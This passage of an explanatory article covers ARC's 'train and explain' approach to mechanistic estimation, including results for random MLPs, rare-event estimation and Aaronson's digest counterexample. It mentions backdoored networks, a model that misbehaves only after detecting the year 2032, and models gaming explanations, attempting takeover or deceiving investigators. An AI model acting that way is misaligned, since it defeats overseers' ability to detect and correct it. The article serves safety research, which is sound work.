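avg_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − avg_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · avg_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

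Since E has the seed, it can follow the training run step by step and add to the explanation as structure develops in the weights. If this takes as much compute as training, the developer needs twice as much in total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst possible weights and E the most helpful explanation.

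This version isn't specific to gradient descent. T could be an algorithm that builds obfuscated circuits, or one that builds the factoring network, in which case E can record the primes as T picks them. Explaining the same weights can therefore be easy for someone who watched the process and infeasible for someone who didn't. On this view, learned networks are special because somebody can observe the process that produces them, whether or not their functions and encodings are simple.

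But the record must describe what really happened. The guarantee for the honest algorithm averages over random seeds, so it wouldn't cover a network whose trainer tampered with the random numbers, as in the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

The estimator also has to take the explanation as correct. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this and record it in π, but there may be no short way to confirm it from the weights. ARC finds this acceptable because the accuracy guarantee covers T and E together. But an outside auditor who receives the weights and the explanation from a developer would have to trust the developer's account of how they were produced. ARC has considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, but it would then have to multiply the estimator's time limit by the size of the weights,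 which it doesn't expect to be practical.

### Results for random networks

ARC began with problems that involve no training. In one, k random directions in n dimensions each define a halfspace, and the task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k halfspaces. Treating the halfspaces as independent gives 1/2ᵏ, which can be wrong. In a plane, two halfspaces whose directions are 60° apart overlap in a wedge of 120°, so the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

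The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) algorithm adds one halfspace at a time. After each step, it replaces the function that marks the points inside all the halfspaces so far with the closest polynomial of low degree. The permitted degree depends on the computing budget, and is 3 in 100 dimensions with as much time as a million samples would take. The final polynomial's average is easy to calculate exactly. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice, and that similar methods work for random logical formulas and for the permanents of random matrices. It later described these as fairly general methods for averages of random products. In 2025, ARC had no solution for halfspaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

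*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns to whole multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates the network's average output on normally distributed inputs. It does this by carrying a statistical summary of the neurons' values from each layer to the next, without ever running the network.

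For example, suppose the sums entering one layer's ReLUs are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The ReLUs' outputs then have an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Take a neuron in the next layer whose weights add up to 1 and whose squared weights add up to 2. If its inputs are uncorrelated, their weighted sum has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.68. Treating this sum as normally distributed too gives an average of 0.57 after the ReLU, and the calculation continues in the same way to the output.

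Versions that use more computation also track how groups of neurons vary together, using statistics called cumulants. They track groups of up to K neurons in full, so K = 2 covers pairs and K = 3 adds triples. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its sum is close to normally distributed and the larger groups matter less. For width n, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/nᴷ.

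Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their algorithm is faster by a factor of n. The result requires ε² to be at most about 1/n².

The tests covered ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4. The true averages were measured with 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The method's error grows with depth, unlike sampling's, and in narrow networks tracking more cumulants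 can make the estimate worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), attributes this to unoptimised code. ARC is offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

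The method does especially well on rare events. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that a failure too rare to appear in tests can become much more likely when conditions change, for example if a model behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and colleagues changed their networks to output 1 only when a final sum exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, sampling is less accurate than always guessing 0 once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. In this case, the mechanistic estimates were therefore much more accurate than the matching sampling principle requires.

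### From random to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is explaining a network with random weights, since every network starts that way. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training. So far, the center has results mainly for the base case.

The current method assumes that large groups of neurons matter less than small ones, but training can make this assumption false. Suppose three neurons each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the third is always the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so a method that tracks only pairs would estimate that all three are +1 one time in eight, when the true frequency is one in four.

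Tracking triples would solve this case, but a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, and any of them could contain a hidden parity. An explanation could simply identify the one group that matters. If gradient descent built that group during training, an algorithm that followed the run might detect it, whereas someone with only the final weights might have to search the possible groups for it.

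Wu and colleagues used their mechanistic estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, by reducing the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, not for partly trained ones. They also expect that handling fully trained networks, or networks chosen by an adversary, will require a record of how the weights arose. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for ordinary text.

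ARC's closest attempt at explaining a trained network uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights stays random, and gradient descent trains the second to match any target function. The explanation contains the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network just before its final activation function. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them. ARC can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, and in 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on less extreme cases. Like the backdoor results, this setup leaves out the part of training that changes the hidden neurons.

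Compression might offer a more general route. A mechanistic estimator that works for random weights may also work for any weights that can't be compressed much. A structured network could then come with a short program that quickly rebuilds its weights, and the estimator could analyse that program instead. The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights. The useful description would then be of the function's output rather than of the weights.

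### Would a digest be enough?

A full record of training can be far larger than the network, so it matters whether a short summary could replace it. Aaronson states Neyman's question about this abstractly. Let x be the training data and random choices, written as n² bits, and let f(x) be the trained model, written as only n bits. Some properties of f(x) may be easy to compute only with access to x. The question is whether a fast algorithm can always condense x into a digest of about n bits from which those properties are still easy to compute.

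Aaronson's candidate counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption:

1. Choose a number N that is the product of two large primes p and q, and a number b whose powers modulo N take as long as possible to repeat.
2. Let the "trained model" be f(x) = bˣ modulo N. This is fast to compute, even for a very long x, by repeated squaring.
3. Let the properties be the values of cˣ modulo N for other numbers c that share no factor with N. The value of bˣ determines all of them, because it fixes where x falls in the cycle of powers, and no other number has a longer cycle.
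4. Someone with x can calculate any cˣ quickly. There is no known fast way to do this from bˣ alone.
5. A short digest exists, namely the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Computing that remainder seems to require the factors of N, and Aaronson sees no other digest that would work.

With N = 33, the primes are 3 and 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If b = 2 and x = 1,234, the model is 2¹²³⁴, which leaves 16 when divided by 33. The digest is 14, the remainder when 1,234 is divided by 20. To find the property for c = 5, one can compute 5¹⁴ instead of 5¹²³⁴, since both leave 31 when divided by 33. For a 600-digit N, someone without the factors would not know (p − 1)(q − 1), the number to divide x by.

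This is only a candidate, since nobody has proved that every other digest fails, and a large quantum computer could factor N. It also fails if the record includes the prime factors of N, because the digest would then be easy to compute. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Geoffroy Couteau proposed a version that should resist quantum computers, using encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. Aaronson worried that someone must know the secret key at the start, and that a complete training record would presumably include it. He suggested that his own version avoids this problem because one could pick N without knowing its factors.

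If the counterexample holds, some questions about a model can be answered from its full training record but not from any short explanation that a fast algorithm could produce from that record. This wouldn't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns averages that anyone can estimate by running the network. In the counterexample, the "model" is just the number bˣ, and nobody can find cˣ by running it.

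### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano (2026), who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, describes the two bets behind its plan in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which is close to the no-coincidence principle. He thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can find a network, a similar search could find the explanation. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

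Christiano's evidence for the second bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns and reliably explained them, all by hand. This is weak support, because mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of explaining, whereas gradient descent doesn't select patterns for being explainable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, including automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

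ARC is still far from these goals. It has explained the smallest AlgZoo network by hand, but Christiano writes in the comments that it can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, meaning that it would require fast solutions to problems believed to have none. That objection would be strong against a method for explaining arbitrary weights, but it is weaker against train and explain, because the explaining algorithm only has to keep up with a search that training already carries out.

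Another commenter argued that alignment is a relation between a model, what people want and the situation, so explaining the model's computation can't determine what counts as misbehaviour. Christiano replied that ARC is working on phenomena with precise definitions. Later, ARC would need a way to refer to facts that can differ from appearances, such as whether a diamond is really present. He has ideas about how to do this but says they are far from complete.

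Others asked whether a model could learn to game the explanations, as it might game tests of its behaviour. Christiano answers that a behavioural test can't distinguish two models that act identically during training, whereas a mechanistic estimate can also reflect what each would do outside training. A developer would ask for the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and the estimate should rise when the model begins trying to take over. Christiano doesn't expect an explanation ever to contain a statement such as "the model is trying to take over". This approach would fail if the model could also deceive the investigators.

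Commenters also asked about systems that keep learning after release. Under train and explain, the explaining algorithm would have to keep running as long as the weights kept changing.
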